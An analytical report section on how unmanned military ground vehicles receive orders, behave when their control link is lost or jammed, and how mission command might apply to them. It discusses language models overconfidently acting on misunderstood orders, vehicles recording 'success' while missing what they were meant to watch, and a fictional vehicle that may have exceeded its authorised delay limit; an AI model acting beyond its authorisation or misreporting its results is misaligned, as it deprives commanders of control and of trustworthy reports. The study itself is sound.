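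The link may also fail between an operator's approval and the shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a former US directive, barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that had lost its link from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It did not rule out finishing an approved shot. The policy section of its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not repeat the 2012 restriction on new targets. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input. A vehicle with no link can't get further input, so it has to break off if it can't complete the engagement within those limits. The policy may have changed since, because a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the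 Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

### What happens in the field

In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says that a ground robot without its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. The article says that either outcome leaves the robot vulnerable, but doesn't explain what a robot does in an uncontrolled state.

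Some vehicles can do more. David Roberts of ARX Robotics says autonomy already has limited uses in Ukraine, such as following coordinates after the connection drops. JawaPos' *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan* (2026) reports that Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, is offering funding for supply robots that can move and return to base by themselves without a link. The funding offer suggests that these abilities are not yet standard.

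After Russian ground robots lost access to Starlink, soldiers began to accompany many of them and control them from nearby, according to a Ukrainian account in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. The robots can keep working, but the soldiers are again exposed to the danger that remote operation was meant to spare them.

There are no published figures for how often Ukrainian ground robots lose their links, how long the losses last or how often the vehicles then stop, return or continue. Ukraine's monthly totals count successful missions, not link failures. The Uran-9 trial in Syria is a rare case with a count, 19 losses of control, but the published accounts don't give the number of missions or hours needed to calculate a rate. Task & Purpose says it is unclear what "loss of control" meant, though it probably meant that the vehicle stopped. Rivero's account for the Modern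 War Institute gives no rate either. The public evidence for choosing between stopping, returning and continuing is therefore anecdotal.

### Jamming and the order to fire

If an operator must confirm every shot over the link, an enemy can stop the weapon from firing by jamming that link. Charter97, a Belarusian news site, describes a RAND wargame in which Russian forces placed backpack jammers before the battle. The jammers substantially limited the American side's use of its robotic combat vehicles, which often sat idle and were lost to enemy fire. The wargame's results depend on its designers' assumptions about jamming, but the tactic is plausible. A patrol could, for example, jam a robotic gun while crossing in front of it.

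An army could instead authorise the vehicle in advance to fire while the link is down, but then nobody would judge the individual shots. In the earlier example with 20 false alerts, the vehicles would fire on all 20 wrong objects, rather than only the 2 that a careful operator allowed.

People need a link to monitor a weapon that fires by itself and to tell it to stop, so human supervision doesn't solve the problem of a lost link. Revised US targeting doctrine envisions AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

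If losing the link switches the weapon to firing by itself, the enemy could choose when this happens by cutting the link, for instance when civilians are on the road. Giving the weapon authority to fire by itself from a fixed time would at least leave that choice with the commander.

### Orders approved in advance

As a compromise, a person can approve an order beforehand and limit it by place, time, target type and expiry. For example, a vehicle might have permission to fire on armoured vehicles on one stretch of road between 6:00 and 7:00. The permission would expire early if the vehicle went ten minutes without contact. The Department of Defense's safety guide could permit such orders, because it allows firing either with direct human consent or under preset criteria that the operator has established or verified.

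Such a vehicle would no longer have fire-order-only autonomy, because a person approves a category of targets in advance and the software chooses which object to shoot. That makes it an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. Whether the advance approval is lawful is a separate question.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal version of this approach, called an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt argues that a commander could likewise make a careful decision before a mission and remain responsible for what the machine does later, when nobody can reach it.

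The directive would come from a long planning process in which commanders worked through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can handle, the missions and limits the commander has authorised, how much risk to accept and who is responsible for each function. During the mission, the software would compare sensor data with the situations in the directive, act within the authorised limits and keep a record for the commander to review once contact returned.

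Devitt argues that if an army considers an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case, it should have to set out the justification in a directive. A commander who signs one based on partial or misleading information has not made a responsible decision. Devitt doesn't endorse any particular autonomous weapon, and her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

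Devitt cites extensive evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely cover what later happens. But she argues that people can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning may work, and that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind.

But this reply leaves out an important safeguard in medicine, where a doctor or relative reads the patient's directive at the bedside and can notice that it no longer fits. On a vehicle without a link, software has to do this, and it can check only the conditions that someone thought to include. Patients also accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander's directive mainly puts other people at risk. Devitt points out that commanders face legal responsibility and moral injury, but this does not mean that the people the vehicle might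 fire on have consented.

Suppose that at 5:00 a commander approves an order for an armed vehicle overlooking a road. Between 6:00 and 7:00, it may fire on armoured vehicles along a 400-metre stretch. The commander expects an enemy counterattack, and no friendly vehicles are due before 7:30. Jamming cuts the link at 6:10. At 6:30 a friendly armoured column enters the stretch, an hour early. The place, time and target type all match the order, so the vehicle fires on its own side unless its software can recognise the column as friendly. An operator with a working link might have heard about the column and refused to fire. The commander had assumed that no friendly vehicles would come, but did not make this a condition of the order.

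Permission that expired after ten minutes without contact would have protected the column, but it would have left the road open to the counterattack for the last 40 minutes. Limiting the order to westbound vehicles would have worked if the column was driving east, but someone would have had to think of it at 5:00. The commander could also have told friendly units to stay off the road until 7:00. This would have worked if every unit had received and followed the instruction, but it would not have protected civilians in a vehicle that the software mistook for an armoured one.

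How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the situation changes. If changes that would alter the commander's decision occur at random, on average once every $\tau$ hours, the chance that none has occurred $t$ hours after contact ends is

$$P=e^{-t/\tau}$$

If such a change happens once every four hours on average, the approval has a 96 percent chance of still being sound after 10 minutes, an 81 percent chance after 50 minutes, when the order in the example ends, and a 14 percent chance after eight hours. A ten-minute approval might therefore be reasonable for a gun covering one empty road, but a vehicle that searched a wood all day without a link would probably be acting on a decision its commander would no longer make.

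## Turning an order into tasks a machine can carry out

A commander's condition can restrain a vehicle only if the software receives it in a form it can check. In the example of the friendly armoured column, the commander's assumption never became part of the order. Orders unrelated to weapons raise the same problem. A person or a program has to turn what the commander means into values that a computer can compare with its map, clock and sensor data.

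### What the software needs from an order

*Army, ASU publish human-autonomy communication tips* (Ellis, 2021) gives an example of the kind of order soldiers would like to give a load-carrying robot, which is to "take that gear up the hill and wait an hour", then continue to the next zone. Saying this is much easier than working a remote control, but the software has to work out which gear and which hill the soldier means, how far up the hill to go, whether the hour starts now or on arrival, and where the next zone is.

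To carry out an order, software needs a defined action, objects it can recognise, a place, a time, limits and a test for completion. Take a harmless order to an unarmed vehicle: "Observe this road from this hill until 06:00 and report vehicles." It sounds complete, but it leaves a lot open:

| Item | In the order | What someone still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Observe and report | Whether to report each vehicle at once or send a list at the end |
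| Objects | Vehicles | Whether bicycles, tractors and parked cars count |
| Place | This road, this hill | Which road and hill on the map, and which stretch of the road |
| Time | Until 06:00 | When to start, and in which time zone |
| Limits | None, except to observe from the hill | Which areas to avoid on the way, and what to do if someone approaches |
| Completion test | None, except the end time | How much of the road the vehicle must have seen, and where it goes afterwards |

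A trained scout would settle most of these points from habit and ask about the rest. The time zone matters because armies often use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is two hours behind Ukrainian time in winter. If the operator means 06:00 local time and the software uses UTC, the vehicle will stay on the hill until 08:00 local time, perhaps in daylight.

### Battle Management Language and C2SIM

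Since 2001, military researchers have tried to give orders a standard form that computers can read. The result, Battle Management Language (BML), began as a tool for training. An officer in a staff exercise could write an order in the usual command software, and simulated units would carry it out without anyone retyping it. A robot can receive the same message. Farmer, Levine and Turnitsa describe the coalition version, C-BML, as an unambiguous language in which command systems, simulations and robots could exchange plans, orders and reports.

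In 2006, the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization set up a group to develop C-BML, and it published the first phase in 2014. C-BML's successor, C2SIM, followed in 2020 and also covers the starting situation, including which units exist and where they are, so that the sender and the receiver begin with the same list of names.

A BML order answers five questions. For the road, the answers might be:

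- **Who:** vehicle 2
- **What:** observe, and report vehicles
- **Where:** from Hill A, the road between the bridge and the farm
- **When:** from receipt of the order until 06:00 local time
- **Why:** to warn a supply column that will use the road at 06:30

Remmersmann, Tiderko and Schade (2013) chose the format for teams of robots because it makes orders short, unambiguous and readable by both people and machines. An operator can check the exact text that the software will use. But a standard format can't guarantee that "Hill A" refers to the same hill on the operator's map and the vehicle's map. If it doesn't, a correctly formatted order will still send the vehicle to the wrong place.

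A standard order may also be too broad for the machine that receives it. *Battle Management Language capable Computer Generated Forces*, a paper on Norwegian and Dutch work, describes this problem in a commercial simulation. The command systems generally issued orders for a whole company, but the simulation could carry out only its built-in tasks. A robot's built-in tasks may be even smaller, such as driving to a point or taking a picture, so other software has to break the order down first.

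### Robots that received orders this way

*Towards duty* (Remmersmann, Trautwein and colleagues, 2016) describes the most ambitious published trial, an exercise in Germany for the country's armed forces. Two ground vehicles and two drones supported an infantry platoon on the move, with tasks that included reconnaissance, securing an area, and detecting snipers and hazardous substances. One user could hand responsibility for a robot to another user, and a robot could request permission for certain tasks, so the order language itself included human confirmation. The exercise was a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that a platoon can use such orders than that robots carry them out reliably. It also led the researchers to suggest additions to the BML standard.

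When an order goes to several robots, software also has to decide which robot does what, and when. There are 60,480 ways to assign six tasks to four robots, counting the sequence in which each robot does its tasks, and about a billion ways to assign ten. Remmersmann, Schade and Schlick (2012) therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the better schedules and recombines parts of them. A planner estimated when each task would start and end and tried to meet the time limits in the order.

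In September 2020 the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, FFI, tried BML on a tracked UGV called Tor at Rena Army Camp. An operator picked a point on a map and the control station sent the mission to the vehicle. The trial used only one task, Move, which sends the vehicle to a coordinate. FFI had tested the vehicle's autonomy modules separately but not together, so the trial provides little evidence that a UGV could carry out a more complicated order.

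FFI's four small drones could accept broader orders, such as covering a location or searching an area. They still needed their own control station and operator, partly because the swarm was immature and required more explicit control than the general interface allowed. An order language may offer high-level commands, but operators will want more detailed ones while they can't rely on the machine to work out the details.

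### What happens to the "why"

The "why" field makes no difference to how the vehicle carries out a task like Move. The vehicle needs a coordinate, and it would take the same route whether the purpose was to warn a supply column or to test the radio. People who read the order may still find the reason useful, especially if they take over the vehicle later.

FFI's drones show how a purpose could change what the software does. When several drones watch one place, whether their views should overlap depends on why the operator wants them there. Overlapping views help to identify one person, for instance, while separate views cover more ground. Software could choose correctly if the "why" field contained "identify" or "give warning" and a developer had linked each term to a way of placing the cameras.

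In that arrangement the purpose is a setting with two values. If the operator writes "to reassure the villagers", the software has no rule for it and must ignore it or ask. A designer could also have the field name another task that this one supports. If headquarters then cancelled the supply column, the software could follow the reference from one order to the other and alert the operator that the vehicle on the hill no longer had anyone to warn. This would not require a general ability to reason about purposes.

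### Breaking the order into steps

FFI's decision software, HAL, breaks a high-level task such as "Cover Location" into smaller ones. Find Location calculates the best place for the sensor, Move takes the drone there, and Point Sensor aims the camera. These tasks are mostly independent, so Find Location doesn't need to account for collisions on the way, or Move for what the camera will look at.

This arrangement is a task hierarchy. The same method gives a plan for watching the road:

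```
Do in order:
  1. Choose a position on the hill with a view of the road
  2. Move there
  3. Point the camera at the road
  4. Repeat until 06:00:
       a. Check that the road is in view
          If not, turn the camera
          If that fails, choose another position on the hill and move there
       b. Detect and track vehicles
       c. Report each new vehicle once
  5. Report the result, with any periods when the road was out of view
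```

Many robots run such a plan as a behaviour tree. The software goes through the tree many times a second, and each step returns one of three results: succeeded, failed or still running. Steps 1 to 5 form a sequence, in which each step must succeed before the next begins. Step 4a is a fallback, which tries options in turn until one succeeds. "Move there" contains its own tree, which handles all the route planning and steering.

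The tree also determines what happens when a step fails. If woods hide the road from every position on the hill, step 1 fails, which makes the whole sequence fail, and the vehicle reports that it can't do the task. A human scout might walk to the next hill. A developer could add that as another fallback, but the order reads "from this hill", and the software can't determine whether the commander chose the hill for its view or because the next one is mined.

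Step 5 is there because of the completion test. If vehicles pass at a steady three an hour and fog hides the road for two hours of a six-hour watch, the unmanned vehicle will report 12 vehicles when 18 have passed. The software will still record a complete success if it tests only whether the clock has reached 06:00. In thick fog all night, it would report an empty road and record the same success. FFI's tracking software handles a similar problem by modelling what each sensor can't detect, so it doesn't treat an object outside a camera's view as gone.

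"Report each new vehicle once" is also harder to carry out than it looks. If a lorry passes behind a barn and the software loses track of it, the software may report it again as a second vehicle. An operator who knows this can ask for pictures with the reports, though this sends more data over the link.

### Language models as translators

Soldiers under fire rarely want to fill in forms, so researchers have long tried to let them speak or type orders in their own words. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) describes early systems in which engineers matched each permitted command to one of the robot's functions by hand. This took a lot of work, and the systems couldn't handle ambiguous requests.

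Speech recognition was also a problem. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) cites 2014 tests of commercial speech software for commanding small robots. Accuracy was generally 70 to 80 percent with a limited vocabulary, but only 5 percent when the software's vocabulary was much larger than the robot needed, probably because more words sounded alike. Even at 75 percent accuracy, four commands in a row would all be recognized correctly only about 32 percent of the time, if errors were independent. A later Army prototype called JUDI used a statistical classifier to identify a soldier's intent, according to ExecutiveGov.

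Large language models removed much of this difficulty, because they can interpret wording that no engineer listed in advance. They can also translate a command into a formal language that a planner can use. One such language is temporal logic, which states what must always or eventually be true. "Get to the hill, but stay out of the village" becomes

$$\lozenge H\ \wedge\ \square\,\neg V$$

where $\lozenge H$ means that the vehicle is eventually on the hill and $\square\,\neg V$ means that it is never in the village. The formula leaves no doubt about how the two parts fit together, though someone still has to define the edge of the village.

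A model can mistranslate an order, so developers put ordinary software between the model and the robot. In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026), a small model, Llama 3 8B, first interprets the command. A parser with a fixed grammar then converts the result into a standard structure and checks it against the elements each action allows. An order to bring something, for example, may include the object, who should receive it, where it comes from and where it should go. If the output doesn't fit the format, the software sends the error message back to the model and prompts it again.

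Checking the model's output against a list of permitted elements catches invented actions and malformed orders. An army can also leave certain actions off the list so that an ordinary sentence can never trigger them. If "fire" is left off, a misheard word can't become an order to fire, and the operator has to give that order separately in its own fixed form. But the check can't detect when the model chooses the wrong permitted element. If a soldier says "Bring the water from the farm" and the model turns "from" into "to", the order still passes.

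Missing information needs a different safeguard, because language models tend to fill gaps with something plausible. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which translates commands for spacecraft that manoeuvre around one another, instructs the model to keep what the operator explicitly asked for and leave any unsupported field blank. Other software verifies the result, and if verification fails, the model tries again, using the original command and its previous answer. Blank fields are useful because software can detect them, whereas an order with an invented end time for the watch on the road would look complete.

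The US Army is also working on translating orders into tasks for ground robots. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated ordinary-language commands together with live semantic maps in August 2026. These maps label objects and places as well as recording their shape, which could help software connect the words "the barn" with a particular building. ExecutiveGov reports no success rates or examples of misunderstood orders, so it is hard to judge how well the technology works.

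The laboratory has other projects of this kind. *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (U.S. Army) describes robots that respond to natural language while they assess battle damage. *Heads-Up, Hands-Off Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI* (Handelman, 2026) presents work for the laboratory on robots that assist medics. The laboratory's COA-GPT is an experimental planning aid for an earlier stage, when a staff is still deciding what to order (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026).

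A translator that runs only before departure also can't help the vehicle when something unexpected happens on the way. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* points out that such translators don't produce the detailed control needed to carry out each sub-task, or feed unexpected events back into the reasoning. In September 2025, the paper described it as still an open challenge for a team of robots to do all this from one ordinary-language command without central control.

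### When the software should ask

Software can request clarification of an unclear order, as a soldier can. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes an interface that sends nothing to the planner until every required field has a value. Given the command "get that robot over there to handle it", the system correctly identified the robot and the location as missing and prompted the user for both.

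Required fields catch only missing values, and an order with every field filled in can still be ambiguous. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses the command "Stay away", which doesn't specify from what. It gives GPT-5 the command, a human demonstration of the movement and the shortest path between the same two points, then asks it to infer what the person was avoiding when they made a detour. If the demonstration avoided several objects, the model returns every possible reading. *Masked IRL* uses these readings as training data, but an operator's screen could show them as a short list to choose from.

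Models don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. *CLARA* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text on vague commands. Without specific guidance, the models tended to be overconfident in their interpretations, and the outcome was often drastically different from what the person wanted. Targeted questions made the results more reliable. The experiments judged arrangements in images and left tests on moving robots for later work, so the results may not apply directly to vehicles. The overconfidence is still worrying for an army, because a vehicle may act on a misunderstood order without asking first.

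Whether a question is worth asking depends on what it costs. If $p$ is the chance that the software's best guess is wrong, $L$ the time lost through a wrong guess and $c$ the time a question takes, asking saves time on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If driving to the wrong hill wastes 40 minutes and a question takes 15 seconds, the software should ask whenever the chance that it has the wrong hill is above about 0.6 percent. If the link is down and an answer would take 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 75 percent, which is a good reason to settle questions before the vehicle leaves. The rule counts only time, and a wrong guess that could hurt someone justifies a much longer wait. The rule also requires a sound estimate of the chance of error, because an overconfident model would put it too low and drive off without asking.

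A high overall success rate can hide a system's failure to ask about ambiguous orders. In a hypothetical test of 100 orders, 80 are clear and 20 are ambiguous. The system carries out all the clear orders correctly. It asks about 12 of the ambiguous ones and gets those right, then guesses at the other 8 and gets half of them right. Its success rate is 96 percent, but it failed to ask in 40 percent of the cases where it should have. A buyer should want both figures, along with the number of unnecessary questions, because a system that queried every order would never miss an ambiguous one, but people would soon stop using it.

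### Translation errors and the read-back

The last safeguard before the vehicle moves is a read-back, in which the system repeats the order as it will carry it out and the operator confirms or corrects it. Soldiers do the same over the radio. How much a read-back catches depends on the type of error:

| Error | Example | Does a read-back catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | The operator means the northern hill, and the software picks the southern one | Usually, if it shows the hill on a map |
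| Missing limit | Nobody told the vehicle to keep out of a farmyard on the way | Only if it shows the route or lists the limits that are blank |
| Unstated assumption | The operator assumes that the radio link works from the hilltop | Rarely |
| Valid plan for the wrong goal | The vehicle watches the road as ordered, but the traffic that matters uses a forest track | No, if it repeats only the task |

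An unclear reference is the easiest problem to catch, provided the read-back doesn't just repeat the operator's words. "Observing this road from this hill until 06:00" sounds right whichever hill the software has chosen, but a marker on a map lets the operator see if it is the wrong one. Similarly, "for the next five hours" could reveal a time-zone error that "until 06:00" would hide.

The system should also produce the read-back from the final structured order. If a language model writes the read-back from the operator's original sentence, the read-back may be correct even though the order sent to the vehicle is wrong. A fixed template that prints each field of the order is safer, though duller to read.

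Missing limits are harder to catch because the operator has to notice something that isn't there. A line such as "Areas to avoid: none" helps, though an operator who sees it on every order will probably stop reading it. If the translation is nearly always right, operators may confirm the read-back out of habit, just as they may approve targets out of habit. The same kind of training test would work here, with the wrong hill put into some read-backs to see whether operators notice.

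The operator may rely on an assumption that never appears in any field. For example, they have no reason to mention the radio link if it has worked from every other hill. Software can check assumptions that developers anticipated, such as by estimating radio coverage at the chosen position before the vehicle leaves. A language model could also list the plan's assumptions, but a full list would include dozens, covering things like the bridge, the weather and the battery, and the operator would have to find the false one.

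A read-back is least useful when the plan is valid but serves the wrong goal. Suppose the commander wants to know whether enemy reinforcements are coming and orders a watch on the main road. The system picks the right road, hill and time, and the operator confirms every field. The reinforcements arrive by a forest track that is visible from the same hill but outside the area given in the order. At 06:00 the vehicle correctly reports that no vehicles used the road and that it has completed its task.

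## Mission-type orders: what they ask and where machines fall short

A human scout watching the main road might also have reported the traffic on the forest track if the commander had explained that the aim was to learn whether enemy reinforcements were coming. Armies that practise mission command depend on subordinates to make such judgments, so mission-type orders include the purpose.

### From Moltke's rule to current doctrine

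In 1858 Helmuth von Moltke, then acting head of the Prussian general staff, watched its annual war games and objected to how much paper and detail went into the officers' orders. He ruled that an order should normally contain only what the subordinate can't determine alone, and that the commander on the spot should decide everything else. The historian Jörg Muth, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, considers this rule still the clearest definition of mission command.

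Prussia's regent, Prince William, also encouraged independence that December with an order against premature interference by superiors. New rifles were so deadly that troops had to stop fighting in columns, which made independence more valuable. Officers still argued about the idea for decades. Opponents feared that nobody could concentrate fire on the enemy if junior leaders chose their own methods. The army committed itself to independence in its 1888 manual, and the word *Auftragstaktik* appeared in German military publications in the 1890s.

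The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, warns against imagining a golden age of mission command. He cites Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War, where junior officers seldom acted independently, partly because better communications let their superiors direct them closely. Some senior commanders, meanwhile, did as they pleased and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy". A UGV likewise needs initiative mainly when its communications link fails, because an operator can otherwise settle whatever the order left open.

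Mission command is now official doctrine in many Western armies. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, argues that no one person in battle knows enough to make every important decision or could keep up with them all, and that the people on the spot often understand the situation best. Commanders therefore state their intent in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

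Commanders give units more freedom in some operations than in others. Breaching a minefield or crossing a river requires close coordination between units, so commanders control these operations more tightly than a pursuit. The US Army is developing autonomous vehicles for breaching, among other jobs, and those vehicles would probably get fairly detailed orders even if they could handle looser ones.

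The Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence on 30 June 2026, but this reorganisation was no sign that it had given up on mission command. Stenson (2026) reports in *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* that the centre's staff and duties moved to its parent command.

Moltke's rule that an order should contain only what the recipient can't determine also helps to explain why machines receive explicit orders. A 1939 US field manual similarly required orders to suit "the intelligence and understanding of the recipient". A vehicle that can determine very little for itself needs a long order, which can get shorter as the software improves. Vehicles in DARPA's Texas experiment didn't need to be given a route, while those in combat in Ukraine usually do. Giving a machine an explicit order is therefore consistent with mission command.

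### What the recipient has to do

A mission-type order is short because the recipient does more of the work, including inferring tasks that the order doesn't mention. The U.S. Army tells commanders to leave out standard procedure and common knowledge in the force. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge will post sentries, look for other crossings and find out who is on the far bank, because years of training have made these tasks obvious.

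The recipient also has to judge when the plan has stopped serving its purpose. In *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, Sonnenberger (2015), a German officer, tests this by asking whether the commander would have assigned the same mission after learning how the situation would develop. To answer, a subordinate has to imagine what the commander would have decided in circumstances the commander never considered.

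If the answer is no, the subordinate may have to depart from the order. In German practice, as Sonnenberger describes it, the situation must have changed fundamentally, and there must be no time or no means to ask. The subordinate must still act within the commander's intent and report as soon as possible. American doctrine goes further and requires soldiers to depart from their orders when they can't contact their commander or when a fleeting opportunity would pass, provided that they stay within the intent. They are also supposed to consider whether acting alone would disrupt the wider operation.

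One of the Army's favourite examples is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones, making their plan useless within minutes. They knew they were there to protect the troops landing by sea, so they could judge what would help. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The defenders greatly overestimated their numbers. Manual writers naturally choose cases that turned out well, but this one shows how much soldiers who know their purpose can still accomplish when their instructions fail.

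Finally, subordinates are accountable to their commander for how they use the authority they receive, although the commander remains responsible for what they do. Sonnenberger observes that people often seem able to judge a departure from orders only afterwards, by whether it succeeded. This can be unfair, because an officer could face a court martial after reasoning as well as another who received a medal.

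### Two orders for one bridge

Suppose enemy troops may reach a bridge during the morning, and a field hospital a few kilometres behind it needs until noon to pack up and leave. The commander could give an explicit order, "Move to this point and watch the bridge," or a mission-type order, "Keep the enemy from using the bridge until noon, so that the hospital can get away."

The explicit order has some gaps, such as how often to report, but software can prompt the operator to fill them. The mission-type order leaves much larger decisions to whoever receives it:

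| Decision left open | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| What counts as using the bridge | Whether one scout on foot matters as much as a column of armoured vehicles |
| Where to wait | Which bank gives a better view, and which offers a way out |
| How to stop the enemy | Whether to block the road, damage the bridge, call for artillery or open fire |
| Whether the bridge must survive | Whether friendly troops will need it in the afternoon |
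| What to do about civilians | Whether refugees may cross, and whether enemy soldiers could be among them |
| How much to risk | What the hospital's escape is worth in vehicles and lives |
| When to ask for help | How soon help could arrive, and whether calling would reveal the position |
| What to do about other crossings | Whether the enemy could reach the hospital by a ford upstream |
| When to stop | Whether the hospital leaves early, or is still packing at noon |

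The stated purpose matters most for the last two rows. If the enemy finds a ford, a subordinate who stays at the bridge will follow the order as worded, but the enemy will capture the hospital. If the hospital is late, a subordinate who understands the purpose will realise that noon was only an estimate and try to stay longer.

A vehicle with fire-order-only autonomy couldn't make all these decisions even with ideal software, because a person has to order each shot and firing is one of the main ways to accomplish the mission. It could still find a good position, block the road and warn an operator about the ford. An army could sensibly give the mission-type order to the operator, who would turn it into explicit orders for the vehicle. This keeps a person's judgement in the mission, but only while the link between operator and vehicle works.

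### Bunker's assessment, principle by principle

In May 2020 the security researcher Robert Bunker published a paper assessing whether mission command could apply to armed robots. He started from the premise that mission command is meant only for people commanding people, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). The paper's publisher, the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), quotes him as writing that no military theorist had imagined armed robots.

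Bunker went through the Army's seven principles of mission command and asked whether each could apply to a machine. Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, summarises the reasons. Six years later Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, revised most of the ratings:

| Principle | Bunker | Bunker's reason | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Software can perform a defined task effectively | Not rated |
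| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows through shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Machines can handle logic but not morality | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Works only for well-defined problems | Yes |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Works only for well-defined problems | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Works only for well-defined problems | Yes, within set bounds |
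| Risk acceptance | Yes | Software can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |

Some of Bunker's evidence is out of date. In 2020 he could point out that computers had beaten people only in clearly defined settings such as chess, go and poker. Language models can now interpret loosely worded orders that no engineer anticipated, which is a large part of what "intent" and "orders" require. But Bunker's main claim was that machine decisions become much worse than human ones as a situation grows more complex, and skill at games or language can't show whether that is true on a battlefield.

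Bunker's "yes" for risk acceptance, which Hepworth and colleagues keep, is too generous. Software can calculate that a route carries a 10 percent chance of losing the vehicle, but accepting that risk means deciding that the hospital's escape is worth it and being prepared to defend the decision afterwards. In a route planner, a person makes that decision by setting the weights, and the software applies it.

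Michael, a US Air Force major, takes a more favourable view in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), finished in the same month as Bunker's paper. Michael calls the seven principles a wise approach to employing autonomous weapons because they keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Bunker asks whether a machine can replace the subordinate, while Michael is mostly concerned with how a human commander should use the machine.

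Michael also cites a survey of soldiers and airmen who direct air strikes. They considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. People's trust in a machine can therefore grow with use, although machines are not capable of trust.

### The case for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues were partly responding to another phrase, "meaningful human control", which has dominated debates about autonomous weapons. They define it as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that such oversight needs a communications link the enemy can attack, slows decisions and gives up much of the advantage of autonomy.

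Under their alternative, which they call meaningful human command, a commander states the intent and limits, and the machine decides how to carry out the mission. The commander keeps authority over the mission and responsibility for it. They took the name from Devitt's proposal for advance control directives, which are documents prepared for foreseeable situations, but their own approach relies on the ordinary habits of mission command.

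Their "yes" is closer to Bunker's "yes and no" than the table suggests. They claim only that a machine can hold a working model of the objectives and constraints, not that it understands a mission as a person does. They also limit its initiative to tested and certified bounds. Bunker accepted that machines could manage something similar in well-defined problems. How much of a real mission would fall inside those bounds is still disputed.

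The "yes" rating for shared understanding is the hardest to defend, because nobody yet knows how to test a machine for it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured only the human side, usually by asking people how well they understand the robot. Nobody has defined or measured the machine's side.

### The casualty evacuation

The new ratings rely heavily on a casualty evacuation story that Hepworth and colleagues describe as fictional. An unconscious soldier needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out an air rescue, so the commander assigns the evacuation to an autonomous UGV.

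The vehicle offers three routes. One is fast but exposed, another is partly hidden by trees but often blocked by debris, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander chooses the partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment above speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the travel time, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation".

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then it meets a fallen tree. The way round would add 7 percent, so it sends a report, which doesn't get through. It sends a second message saying that it is going ahead, and takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through and approves. The soldier reaches the field hospital.

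Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as initiative, in which the vehicle relaxed one of the commander's constraints to serve the larger aim. But read literally, the order required the vehicle only to notify the commander, not to wait for permission, so driving on broke no rule. Elsewhere the paper treats 5 percent as the most delay the commander allowed, in which case the vehicle exceeded its authority. Software could also read the order in either way, since the people who invented it did.

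On either reading, the commander forgot to say what the vehicle should do if a report failed. One more sentence would have covered this: "If you can't reach me within a minute, take any covered detour that adds less than 15 percent, and report when you can." A vehicle with that rule would have behaved the same way without understanding why it was carrying a wounded soldier. We therefore can't tell from the behaviour in the story whether the machine understood intent or had a sensible rule for lost links.

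The order also has a less obvious gap, because the 5 percent condition applies only when the vehicle leaves the route. If the vehicle stayed on the route but drove at half speed, the journey would take twice as long and the order would not require it to report the delay. A human driver would report it anyway, knowing what the commander cares about.

The detour also isn't what armies mean by departing from an order. Sonnenberger's first condition is a fundamental change in the situation, but the commander knew from the start that debris often blocked this route. The mission didn't change either, since the vehicle was still taking the same soldier to the same surgeon. Any subordinate is ordinarily free to choose the method, including how to get round a tree. The delay also mattered little. If the planned journey took 30 minutes, the detour added just over two minutes, 36 seconds more than the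 threshold.

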